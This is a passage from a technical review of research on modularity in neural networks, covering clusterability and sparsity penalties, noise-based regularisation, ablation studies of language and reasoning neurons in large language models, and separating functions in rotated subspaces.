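where L_CE is the usual prediction error and λ sets how much clusterability is worth. Golechha and colleagues used λ = 40, so raising C from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 12. A classifier with ten classes that guesses evenly has a prediction error of only about 2.3, so the pressure to separate the clusters is strong.

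When the researchers applied a version of Filan and colleagues' clustering to an ordinary image network, even the best division into two clusters had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Training with the penalty could separate clusters almost completely. A small transformer learned to add numbers perfectly on a clock-like scale while every component became fully clustered. The choice of clusters could be arbitrary, so they cut each layer into four equal blocks, because starting from clusters found in the data gave no lasting benefit.

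The penalty made circuits smaller. For each class in an image network, Golechha and colleagues deleted the connections that did not contribute and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. The connections between clusters made up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so removing them cannot directly explain the difference, and the penalty must also have changed how the rest of the network worked.

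Smaller circuits did not mean more specialised clusters. Golechha and colleagues ran the image network with only one cluster active, to test whether that cluster was sufficient for recognising a class, and with only that cluster switched off, to test whether it was necessary. In the clustered network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But when they ran the same test on an ordinary network, arbitrary blocks of neurons specialised in classes too. Any quarter of a layer will matter more for some classes than for others, so to show that clustering causes specialisation, the clusters have to be more specialised than these arbitrary blocks.

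Clusters in language models showed even less specialisation. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model, on chemistry questions from several categories. Hardly any cluster specialised in a category, with or without the penalty, and the clustered model performed worse. In a clustered GPT-2, switching off all but one cluster in a middle layer left the model wrong on 80% of samples, far more than in an ordinary GPT-2. When a single cluster was enough for a correct answer, usually only one or two of the four clusters worked alone, whereas in the ordinary model three or four often did. The penalty may therefore have removed some duplication without giving the clusters recognisable functions. These tests used zero ablation, so spoofing may have caused some of the errors.

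Golechha and colleagues suggest that their clusters may be the wrong size for the functions they tested. Another likely reason is that the penalty applies to individual weight matrices. In a transformer, other components can mix information from different clusters through the residual stream, so cleanly separating the clusters within one matrix does not separate them in the whole model.

### A penalty on every connection

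The penalty can also apply to all connections, so that training determines where any boundaries form. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained 30 networks in each condition on five arithmetic rules at once. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and had to give the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with separate output neurons for each rule.

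Their main penalty was L1, which pulls every weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is. Weights that contribute little therefore end up close to zero. An L2 penalty, which is based on squared weights, pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small connections in place.

To extract the part for a rule, Shi and colleagues set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured how much the rule's output changed. In each weight matrix, they kept roughly the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, or fewer if many had almost no effect, and deleted the rest. Unlike the learned masks of Csordás and colleagues, this method chooses weights without training, so it is less able to create a new function.

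The extracted parts preserved their own rules well, keeping an average of 95% of the full network's accuracy in a side experiment with three networks. Without the penalty, they were larger and preserved their rules less completely. Shi and colleagues found the same general pattern with logical rules, with pictures of digits as input, and in 23 runs of a small transformer.

Accuracy on the other rules fell, as it should if the parts are selective, but the method itself causes much of this drop. The weights that lead to the multiplication outputs cannot affect the addition outputs, so they score zero for addition and the method removes them from the addition part. That part would then fail at multiplication even if both rules used the same hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues also did not report whether multiplication survives when the addition part is deleted. It did not survive in the networks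 of Csordás and colleagues, where the two operations shared outputs.

Random guessing also gets a fairly high relative accuracy, because accuracy here counts individual binary digits. If the full network gets 80% of the digits right, guessing gets 50%, for a relative accuracy of 0.63. In another set of networks, the researchers gave one rule extra weight in training. The gap between a part's relative accuracy on its own rule and on the other rules was at most about 0.19 in those networks.

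Better evidence comes from a score for how far each weight's effects are concentrated on one rule. Let pᵣ be the share of a weight's total effect that falls on rule r, counting only rules for which the extraction selected the weight. With five rules, the weight's score is

z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight's score z is 1 if it affects only one rule, 0.375 if it affects two equally, and 0 if it affects all five equally. The score M for a layer's incoming weights is the average of z, with more influential weights counting for more.

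In the deepest hidden layer, the median M was 0.883 with a fairly strong L1 penalty and 0.277 without it. The penalised networks' median was only 0.516 at the first checkpoint, so they developed this specialisation during training. Doubling the penalty gave about the same final score, 0.874. The first hidden layer remained only weakly specialised.

The effect is large across many training runs, and the control differs only in the penalty, so a sparsity penalty can control how specialised weights become. But the deepest hidden layer sits directly before the separate outputs, where specialisation is easiest. If a neuron there feeds only the addition outputs, all of its incoming weights count as specific to addition, even if they carry signals that earlier layers computed for several rules. The result therefore fits a network with a shared early stage and separate final stages better than one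 with five separate calculators.

It also seems to conflict with Filan and colleagues' finding that networks with an L1 penalty were less clustered than their shuffled copies. This is partly because M measures whether a weight serves one rule, which doesn't require the weights to form groups with weak links between them. The task may also matter. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to calculate 512 polynomials from the same two inputs, those with an L1 penalty were usually more clustered than their shuffled copies. The polynomials share a small set of terms, such as x² and xy², which a network can calculate separately and then combine. Digit classification has no such obvious components.

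### Reassembling a rule from extracted parts

A module should also work in new arrangements, and Shi and colleagues tested this without further training. Their target was the composite rule a(a + b), which they assembled in two ways:

1. The addition part calculated a + b. They rounded its outputs to binary digits and gave them, together with a, to the multiplication part.
2. The squaring part calculated a² and the multiplication part calculated ab. They gave both results to the addition part.

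With the stronger penalties, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on its own outputs for a(a + b). The extracted parts must therefore have kept enough of their functions to work on numbers that other parts had produced. This is a stricter test than testing one part alone on the original problems, because an error in one part passes to the next.

The result is still weaker evidence of reusable modules than it may seem. The network had already learned a(a + b) as one of its five rules, so recombination did not give it a new ability. More importantly, the experimenters did the routing by taking a finished answer from the output neurons and feeding it back in as a new input, which the network never does by itself. This avoids the internal routing that Csordás and colleagues suspected of preventing reuse in ordinary networks. Someone could also use the complete network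 to add, then feed the answer back in and use it to multiply. This would probably work for any network that can do both operations, whether or not it has modules. Shi and colleagues did not report this control, but they found that parts from networks trained without the penalty could also be recombined.

### Noise that grows with activity

Sparsity limits the number of connections but does not directly penalise a neuron for mixing unrelated signals. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found a penalty that comes closer to doing so. It is based on the observation that biological neurons fire more variably when more active.

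The networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned four unrelated functions, each of which turned one input into one output. A network could keep the four calculations separate, or mix them in its hidden layers and separate them at the end. During training, each neuron's activation h received random noise with a variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the variance was the same for all activations, and the network mixed the signals. With α = 1 or 2, the variance grew with the size of the activation, and the connections separated into four groups.

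In a network with one hidden layer, the noise increases the expected squared error by

σ² Σ w² |h|^α

where σ sets the strength of the noise, h is a hidden neuron's activation and w is one of its outgoing weights. When α is 0, the activation drops out and leaves an ordinary L2 penalty, which is no higher for neurons that mix signals. When α is larger, a neuron that is both very active and strongly connected to the output is costly.

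Mixing signals can then be harmful. Suppose one neuron carries x₁ + x₂, another carries x₂, and the network recovers x₁ by subtraction. If x₁ is 1, x₂ is 10 and each neuron is off by about 10% of its activity, the errors are about 1.1 and 1, each about as large as x₁ itself. A neuron that carried only x₁ would be off by about 0.1. The neurons' nonlinear response also matters. In a linear network, some ways of mixing signals do no extra harm, and Qian and colleagues found no groups when they trained one with the same noise.

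They then removed the noise and added a similar term, Σ w²h² over all layers, directly to the training error. This weighted-activity penalty also produced four groups. L2 alone did not, and L1 gave sparse connections without clean groups. Dropout did produce groups, as their theory predicts, because switching neurons off at random disturbs the network more when those neurons are more active. This may help explain why dropout often made networks more clustered in Filan and colleagues' experiments.

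The method can also find where a task requires mixing. Only the first layer combined inputs when two of them had to be combined before the functions were applied, and only the last layer combined results when two of them had to be combined afterwards. But the number of training examples needed to find the groups grew exponentially with the number of independent functions, which would be a serious obstacle for a model with thousands of skills.

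With enough data, networks trained with the penalty tolerated noise better than networks trained with L2. Qian and colleagues also report that modular wiring helps a network generalise to new combinations of inputs, but they tested this on different networks, whose separate pathways they had built in from the start. These networks learned functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ each take one number. One example was a bell-shaped surface, which a network can calculate by squaring each input, adding the squares and applying a final function. The training data covered only points where both inputs had the same sign.

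The networks with a separate pathway for each input usually predicted the surface correctly where the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse. The researchers examined what each pathway calculated and found that it had learned to square its input, apart from scaling and an added constant, so the wiring had separated the functions. However, they had chosen wiring that matched the structure of the problem, and the pathways had no links until their outputs were combined. Even so, two or three of 20 networks found another function that fitted the training data and failed elsewhere. No one has tested whether a network that becomes modular through the weighted-activity penalty would generalise as well.

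### How much control wiring provides

Clustering the neurons of a trained network only detects possible modules. Filan and colleagues also tried to create clusters by assigning hidden neurons to ten groups before training, then strengthening the initial weights within groups and weakening those between them. In pruned networks trained on digits, this reduced the average share of a group's connection strength that went outside the group from 74% to 48%, without reducing accuracy. It worked much less well in convolutional networks. The method gave some control over wiring, but they did not test whether the groups had different functions.

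Béna and Goodman controlled the wiring and, in their clearest case, the function, by choosing which digit each subnetwork received. Golechha and colleagues chose which neurons belonged together but could not assign them a task. The penalties used by Shi and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues encourage specialisation, but training determines where it develops.

Shi and colleagues tried to influence how a network divided its weights among the rules by making errors on one rule count five times as much. The effects were not confined to the favoured rule and did not always help it. Favouring multiplication or a(a + b) improved accuracy on all five rules, and the parts for the other rules grew too. Favouring a² or b² raised accuracy on that rule but lowered average accuracy on the others. Favouring addition lowered accuracy even on addition itself. A developer who wanted to confine a dangerous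 skill to a chosen part of a network could not rely on this method and would need to train with labels marking which examples teach the skill.

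## Language and reasoning neurons in six large language models

Developers train most language models without a penalty that keeps skills apart, but a model may still separate them by itself. To test for this, researchers need a hypothesis about which skills belong together, and several groups have based theirs on the human brain. Neuroscientists have found a network of brain regions that responds strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic or computer code. People with damage confined to these regions can lose much of their language and still calculate and reason about what others believe. Other brain networks handle demanding problems such as mathematics and logic, reasoning about other minds, and predicting how objects will behave.

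### A test borrowed from brain scanning

Neuroscientists locate the language network by comparing brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this comparison to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the units whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences. They then set the top 1% of units to zero in ten models. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the damaged Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" and produced little else. Scores on grammar tests fell sharply across the ten models, while removing the same number of random units had little effect.

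Results for reasoning were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for social reasoning units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for social reasoning.

Even the language result is hard to interpret. The units are individual numbers in the residual stream, so setting one to zero also deletes what earlier layers have written there. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, add that a few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation tends to select these units, and just rounding their values can ruin a model's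 performance. A random set of units would contain few of them, so random units with equally large activations would be a better control.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words. They therefore could not show that reasoning survives the loss of language, as it does in some patients.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with less favourable results. Removing the units selected for mathematics or social reasoning did no more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On three tests of social reasoning, removing the mathematics units did more damage than removing the social ones. The selection may have been too crude,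 since the mathematical comparison used only addition and subtraction and the social one only ten stories of each kind. But a unit can also be very active during a task with little influence on the answer.

### Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer

Han and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, using a method called attribution patching. It starts from a minimal pair, two nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Let D be the model's raw score for 101 minus its score for 102. The score for neuron i is

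attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂D/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation on each of the two problems. The derivative is the amount by which D changes per unit of activation.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 7 for 86 + 15 and 4 for 86 + 16, and D rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. The neuron's score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which estimates how much D would fall if an experimenter replaced the 7 with the 4. A neuron whose activation goes from 9 to 2 but has no influence on D scores zero, as does a neuron with the same activation on both problems.

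Attribution patching is faster than swapping neurons one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models in the study, has about 2.4 million MLP neurons, so swapping each one separately would take that many runs for every problem. Attribution patching needs only one run on each problem and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each part of a network affects the output. But it assumes that the output changes in a straight line with a neuron's activation, so it can be wrong for a neuron whose effect changes between the two activations. Hanna and colleagues use a refined version that measures the slope at several points between the two problems. They note that such methods rank components better than they measure the size of each effect. Han and colleagues use only the ranking to choose neurons, then test those neurons by ablation.

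They collected 46 tasks in four domains:

- **Language** (8 tasks) included choosing between "stand" and "stands" and forming the plural of an invented word.
- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks) covered arithmetic, logic, and short programs whose output the model had to predict.
- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks) included questions such as whether a rubber duck or an iron chain floats.
- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks) included working out how someone feels after winning or losing a competition.

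The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Han and colleagues kept only pairs where a model got both problems right, and used a task only if the model got both right in at least 60% of the task's pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

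They calculated the scores at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer. This favours neurons that help to choose the answer over neurons that process the problem or calculate intermediate results at earlier positions. They also left out attention heads. A "language neuron" in this study is therefore an MLP neuron that helps to pick the right word or ending, which is a much narrower role than understanding language.

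### How much the neuron sets overlap

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set has 2,000 neurons, these averages correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, but two tasks in the same domain typically differ in more than three quarters of their top neurons. We would expect more overlap if one compact module did all the formal reasoning.

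The tasks nonetheless form clear groups. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps, and required to produce four groups, came close to reproducing the four domains. Its agreement with them was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This supports the proposed boundaries, but it doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups, because Han and colleagues fixed that number beforehand.

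Neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, rather than in separate layers for subjects such as physics. Language neurons also appeared in early layers.

Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce such groups without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using word counts, two kinds of word representation and a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. The sentence model did best, with an agreement of 0.39. They also ran regressions, which showed that two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure was used. The effect was weakest with the sentence model, with a coefficient of 0.14 against 0.38 to 0.47 for the others. Similar meaning may explain a good part of the grouping, though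 apparently not all of it.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. The method looks for neurons that help the model choose between two answers just before it gives one, so tasks might share neurons only because they have the same kind of answer. Han and colleagues group arithmetic with code because people use the same brain network for both. But many of their programs print a number, and neurons that raise the scores of numbers would be useful in both kinds of task. Comparing programs that print numbers with programs that print words would help to separate these explanations.

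The other control was GPT-2, which did not separate the kinds of reasoning. It got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3 to 9% of the pairs in the three reasoning domains, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It usually ranked the same answer higher for both problems in a pair, which guarantees a mistake on one of them. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains in GPT-2, but this ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks.

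This is evidence that the method doesn't create the groups by itself, but it is weaker evidence that the groups reflect reasoning. If a model hardly changes its answer between the two problems, it has few neurons that switch the answer, so attribution patching would find little to group, whatever causes the groups in larger models.

### Removing one task's neurons during another task

Han and colleagues tested the neurons selected for one task by ablating them while the model did a different task. For example, they could take the neurons for choosing between "stand" and "stands", give the model 86 + 15, and set those neurons to the activations they have on 86 + 16. If the neurons play no role in addition, the model should still prefer 101. Han and colleagues ran this test on all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. It is harder than most tests in the field because neurons are never tested on the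 task used to select them.

On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. These are the losses by domain:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

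The pattern also held in the other direction. Performance on each domain's tasks fell more when that domain's own neurons were removed than when another domain's were, so these are double dissociations. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant in either direction.

The overall figure of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has so many tasks that it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. Weighting each domain equally gives an average loss of about 19 points. Nine of the formal tasks are also arithmetic, and several of those differ only in whether the numbers are written as digits or words, so part of the loss within this domain comes from comparing nearly identical tasks.

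The counterfactual ablation that Han and colleagues used could also make the domains look more separate than they are, because it misses neurons that have the same activation on both problems, such as a language neuron that helps the model read a sum. Han and colleagues checked this indirectly by repeating the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation, which disturb such neurons too. With either method, removing any domain's neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points on average. The separation therefore doesn't depend on using counterfactual ablation, at least in this model.

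The size of the damage does, however. These are the losses on other tasks in the same domain:

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual ablation misleads the model by inserting activations from a problem with the other answer. The other two methods mostly remove information, and the model then loses only a few points. So the selected neurons carry information specific to their domain, but the model can largely do without them. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the rest of the network may compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

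A developer who wanted to switch off a skill in a working model could not use counterfactual ablation, because they would not have a matching second problem for every request. Setting the physics neurons to zero lowered accuracy on other physics tasks by less than four points, which leaves nearly all of the skill in place.

Removing more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less selective. Han and colleagues varied the number of neurons in the same model, again with counterfactual ablation. These are average losses, with each domain counted equally:

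| Share of neurons ablated | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The top 0.1% is thus only the most specialised part of a larger set of neurons that affect the answers, and many of the others affect several domains. Davies's warning that incomplete removal can produce a double dissociation between tasks that share the same components therefore applies here.

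Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the model still correctly said that the heated band would pull back less strongly, but it made mistakes in grammar and word formation. With the top 5% of physics neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This is only one example from one model, but its output was far more coherent than the repeated "fool" from Mistral-7B, even though Han and colleagues removed a larger share of units. They chose neurons that affect which word the model outputs, while AlKhamissi and colleagues deleted parts of the shared channel that every later layer uses as input.

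### What six models add to one

Most ablation studies discussed so far examined one trained network or a few small ones. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in all six of their models. Overlap within domains was 3.5 to 5.9 times the overlap across domains, and ablation lowered scores by 18 to 26 points within domains and by 2 to 4 points across them.

Task pairs can be ranked within each model by how much their neurons overlap, for instance addition with logic above addition with buoyancy. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.70, measured by Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this means that two models agreed about 85% of the time on which of two task pairs ranked higher. For the effects of ablation, the correlation was 0.59, or about 80% agreement.

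This agreement is about how the tasks group together, not which neurons the models use, since neuron 500 in a Llama layer has no counterpart in Qwen. A developer who has found the physics neurons in one model would have to search again in the next, but could reasonably expect a similar grouping there.

The six models differ in design, size and training data, so their agreement is better evidence of a general pattern than agreement among retrainings of one design from different seeds. Each model also had its own random start, so the broad grouping can hardly be an accident of one seed. But the study can't show how much models that differ only in their seed would vary, for example in how many neurons are involved in social reasoning or how separate those neurons are. The models are also not fully independent, because two are from Mistral, two are from Qwen, and all six were trained on large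 collections of human writing.

Agreement between models also cannot correct a problem with the tasks. All six models received the same 46 tasks, so if tasks with numerical answers share neurons because their answers are numbers, this will happen in every model. Jonas and Kording would have got the same misleading results however many copies of their chip they had tested. Testing the six models on new tasks, chosen by people with a different theory of how to divide up reasoning, would be more informative than testing a seventh model on the same ones.

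Han and colleagues conclude from the agreement that saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation. Brains save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, and some neuroscientists think this is why brains are specialised. But nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using many neurons at once. They suggest that the cause is interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may take logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and these calculations could disturb one another if they used the same neurons. Learning about one subject could also overwrite what the network knows about another.

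The argument about energy is convincing but limited. The interference explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not vary interference. The comparison with the brain depends on which brain network people would use for each task, and Han and colleagues note that nobody has checked this with brain recordings for many of the 46 tasks.

### Can one language task's circuit do another?

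Han and colleagues did not test sufficiency, which would require keeping a domain's neurons and disabling the rest. Their results therefore show that disabling the selected neurons causes selective harm, but not that those neurons can do the reasoning on their own. Hanna and colleagues had already run a related test in five smaller models, with two to eight billion parameters.

The tasks fall into two groups. Formal tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Functional tasks use language for something else, such as naming a country's capital, keeping track of which object is in which box, or solving GPT-2's puzzle about who received the drink. In human brains, the language network handles formal tasks, while functional tasks rely heavily on other regions.

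For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit of connections that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from an altered problem. The circuits were therefore sufficient by construction, and on average they contained between 0.7% and 3% of the connections.

The circuits for different formal tasks hardly overlapped, though they should overlap strongly if the model had a single language module. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, which Hanna and colleagues call a backbone. Leaving out the connections that all the circuits shared lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the backbone doesn't explain all of the sharing. The use of words in the functional problems doesn't explain all of it either.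 In Llama-3, circuits for plain sums and for repeating a random piece of text, which involve no grammar, still overlapped with those for formal tasks by 0.09 on average.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. They measured how much of the performance it restored:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the whole model's score, m_∅ is its score when all activations come from the altered problem, and m_C is the circuit's score. If the whole model scores 3, the altered run scores −3 and the circuit scores −2.4, then F is 0.6/6 = 0.1. The circuit recovers only a tenth of the difference between the altered run and the whole model, so the model still prefers the wrong answer.

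When Hanna and colleagues tested one formal task's circuit on another formal task, the median F was 0.11. Between functional tasks, it was 0.14. Between formal and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Clustering the tasks by these scores grouped all five formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The division was clearer when the circuits were built from whole components or single output values instead of connections.

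This supports a real difference between the two groups, and it comes from testing what circuits can do rather than what removing them harms. But an F of 0.11 is far too low to indicate a shared language module, because a circuit that can choose the right verb can contribute very little to choosing the right pronoun. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) argues for more sharing in at least this part of grammar, as its title indicates.

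The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. When Han and colleagues widened their sets to the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for circuits large enough to do their tasks. The studies used different components and tasks, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but both results suggest that only a small number of highly specialised neurons are sharply separated. Hanna and colleagues' circuits, built from whole heads and MLP blocks, needed around a quarter of the model to do their tasks, so it would be surprising if 0.1% of the neurons were enough.

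### Searching without preset domains

Han and colleagues decided beforehand which tasks belong together. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm group neurons and texts at the same time. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each text in a varied collection, compared with its usual response. The algorithm then divided both neurons and texts into K modules, so that the neurons in each module responded strongly to its own texts. It maximised

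L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average response inside the modules and B rewards modules of similar size. The size of a module is its number of neurons times its number of texts, and B is the harmonic mean of these sizes. Two modules of size 5 give B = 5, while sizes of 9 and 1 give only 1.8. Without this term, the algorithm tends to produce one huge module and several tiny ones. It moves one neuron at a time to whichever module raises L the most, does the same with the texts, and repeats this until nothing changes.

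With K set to 5, the three-billion-parameter model had one module for both mathematics and code, and others for writing, role-playing, information retrieval and languages other than English. The shared module gives some independent support to Han and colleagues' decision to put mathematics and code in one domain. With larger values of K, the modules split into narrower ones. For example, the programming module at K = 10 became separate modules for debugging and software systems at K = 20.

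The modules' activity carries information about what a text is for. In the seven-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of 20 modules sorted new texts into seven categories, such as coding and translation, with 82% accuracy. With modules found by K-means, a standard clustering method, accuracy was 79%, so most of this information doesn't depend on the new algorithm. It would also be useful to compare the modules with random groups of neurons.

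The method assumes much of the structure it reports. It assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so it cannot show that a neuron serves both mathematics and writing. Yu and colleagues say this restriction simplifies the problem and that later analysis could find a neuron's other roles. The method would also divide any network into K modules of roughly similar size. Its evidence is about which neurons are active together, and Jamaa and colleagues found that activity can be a poor guide to what a model needs. The next step would be to ablate the module for mathematics and code and test whether the model can still write.

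*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* also links skills to parts of language models, but reports a less modular organisation. It describes distinct clusters with different patterns of skills, but not the highly localised specialisation found in some brains. It compares this to the more distributed organisation of bird and small-mammal brains.

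## Modules that do not line up with single neurons

A network can keep two functions completely separate without having a single neuron that belongs to only one of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and carries two numbers, a for one function and b for another, in this form:

h₁ = (a + b)/√2

h₂ = (a − b)/√2

If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are about 2.83 and 1.41. The next layer can recover both numbers, because (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = a and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = b. Deleting h₁, by setting it to zero, changes the recovered a from 3 to 1 and the recovered b from 1 to −1. Deleting h₂ also makes both recovered numbers wrong. An experimenter who can only delete neurons would conclude that the two functions can't be separated.

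We can plot the layer's activity as a point on a graph, with h₁ on one axis and h₂ on the other. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures a and the other measures b, apart from a change of sign that makes no difference. The experimenter can then delete a by setting the point's position on the a axis to zero. This changes h₁ from 2.83 to 0.71 and h₂ from 1.41 to −0.71, but b is still exactly 1. Each new axis is a simple subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of a layer's activations. In a real network, a subspace may contain dozens of directions, each mixing hundreds of neurons.

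### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of things, such as the colour of a stimulus and its direction of motion. Many neurons in language models also seem to respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) therefore concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can carry three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and the next layer can cut off the negative readings at zero. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5, so the arrangement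 works well only if features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned such arrangements.

Superposition and mixed selectivity describe how a network stores features, but they don't show whether its functions are separable. A network could pack a hundred grammatical features into one subspace and a hundred facts about physics into another. Its neurons would be hard to interpret, but deleting either subspace would leave the other function intact. Conversely, every neuron could have one clear meaning while every task depended on all of them. Saha and colleagues base their study on this distinction and argue that only a double dissociation can show that two functions are separable.

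### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates z = Qh. They divide these coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. To ablate A, they set its block to zero and convert the result back into neuron activations with the inverse of Q. The three levels differ in what Q may do:

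- **Permutation.** Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. This is the kind of module that most ablation studies look for.
- **Rotation.** Q may turn the axes but must preserve all lengths and angles, as in the two-neuron example.
- **Bounded invertible map.** Q may also stretch and skew the space, within a limit.

Each level includes the one before it. The third level is needed when, for example, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b. Any rotation that removes b from one coordinate leaves a mixture of a and b in the other. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ separates them, because it gives a, and h₂ is already b. The limit on stretching matters because a map without one could separate almost anything. If h₂ were only b/1,000, recovering b would require multiplying h₂ by 1,000, which would also multiply any noise in it.

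For networks with explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts, one to answer task A from A's block alone and the other to answer task B from B's block alone. They call this a task sufficiency objective, but it is weaker than the sufficiency test for ablation because it shows only that a new readout can find the answer in the block, not that the network itself could do the task with that block alone.

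Pretrained image and language models have no such tasks, so Saha and colleagues trained Q on groups of related inputs. A picture of a cat, for instance, comes with the same scene in another artistic style and a different scene in the same style. Training moves the two versions of the scene close together in the content block, relative to other images, by minimising

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

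where s⁺ is the similarity between the matching images, the sum covers the images they are compared with, and τ sets how strongly the closest images count. A second term does the same for the style block.

They measure the result of an ablation with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max[min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0]

S₁ and S₂ are the accuracy losses on the tasks that the two ablations should harm, and C₁ and C₂ are the losses on the tasks they should spare. The index uses the smaller intended loss and the larger unintended one, so a strong effect in one direction cannot make up for a weak one in the other.

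### Recurrent networks that look unmodular

Saha and colleagues applied the method to 256-neuron recurrent networks that each learned 11 tasks. The tasks come from *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, in which Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) found clusters of specialised neurons in some networks but not in others, depending on the activation function. Softplus outputs are always positive and have no upper limit, while tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1.

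The main comparison used two tasks with nothing obvious in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues first scored each neuron by how much its activity varied in each task:

(V_A − V_B)/(V_A + V_B)

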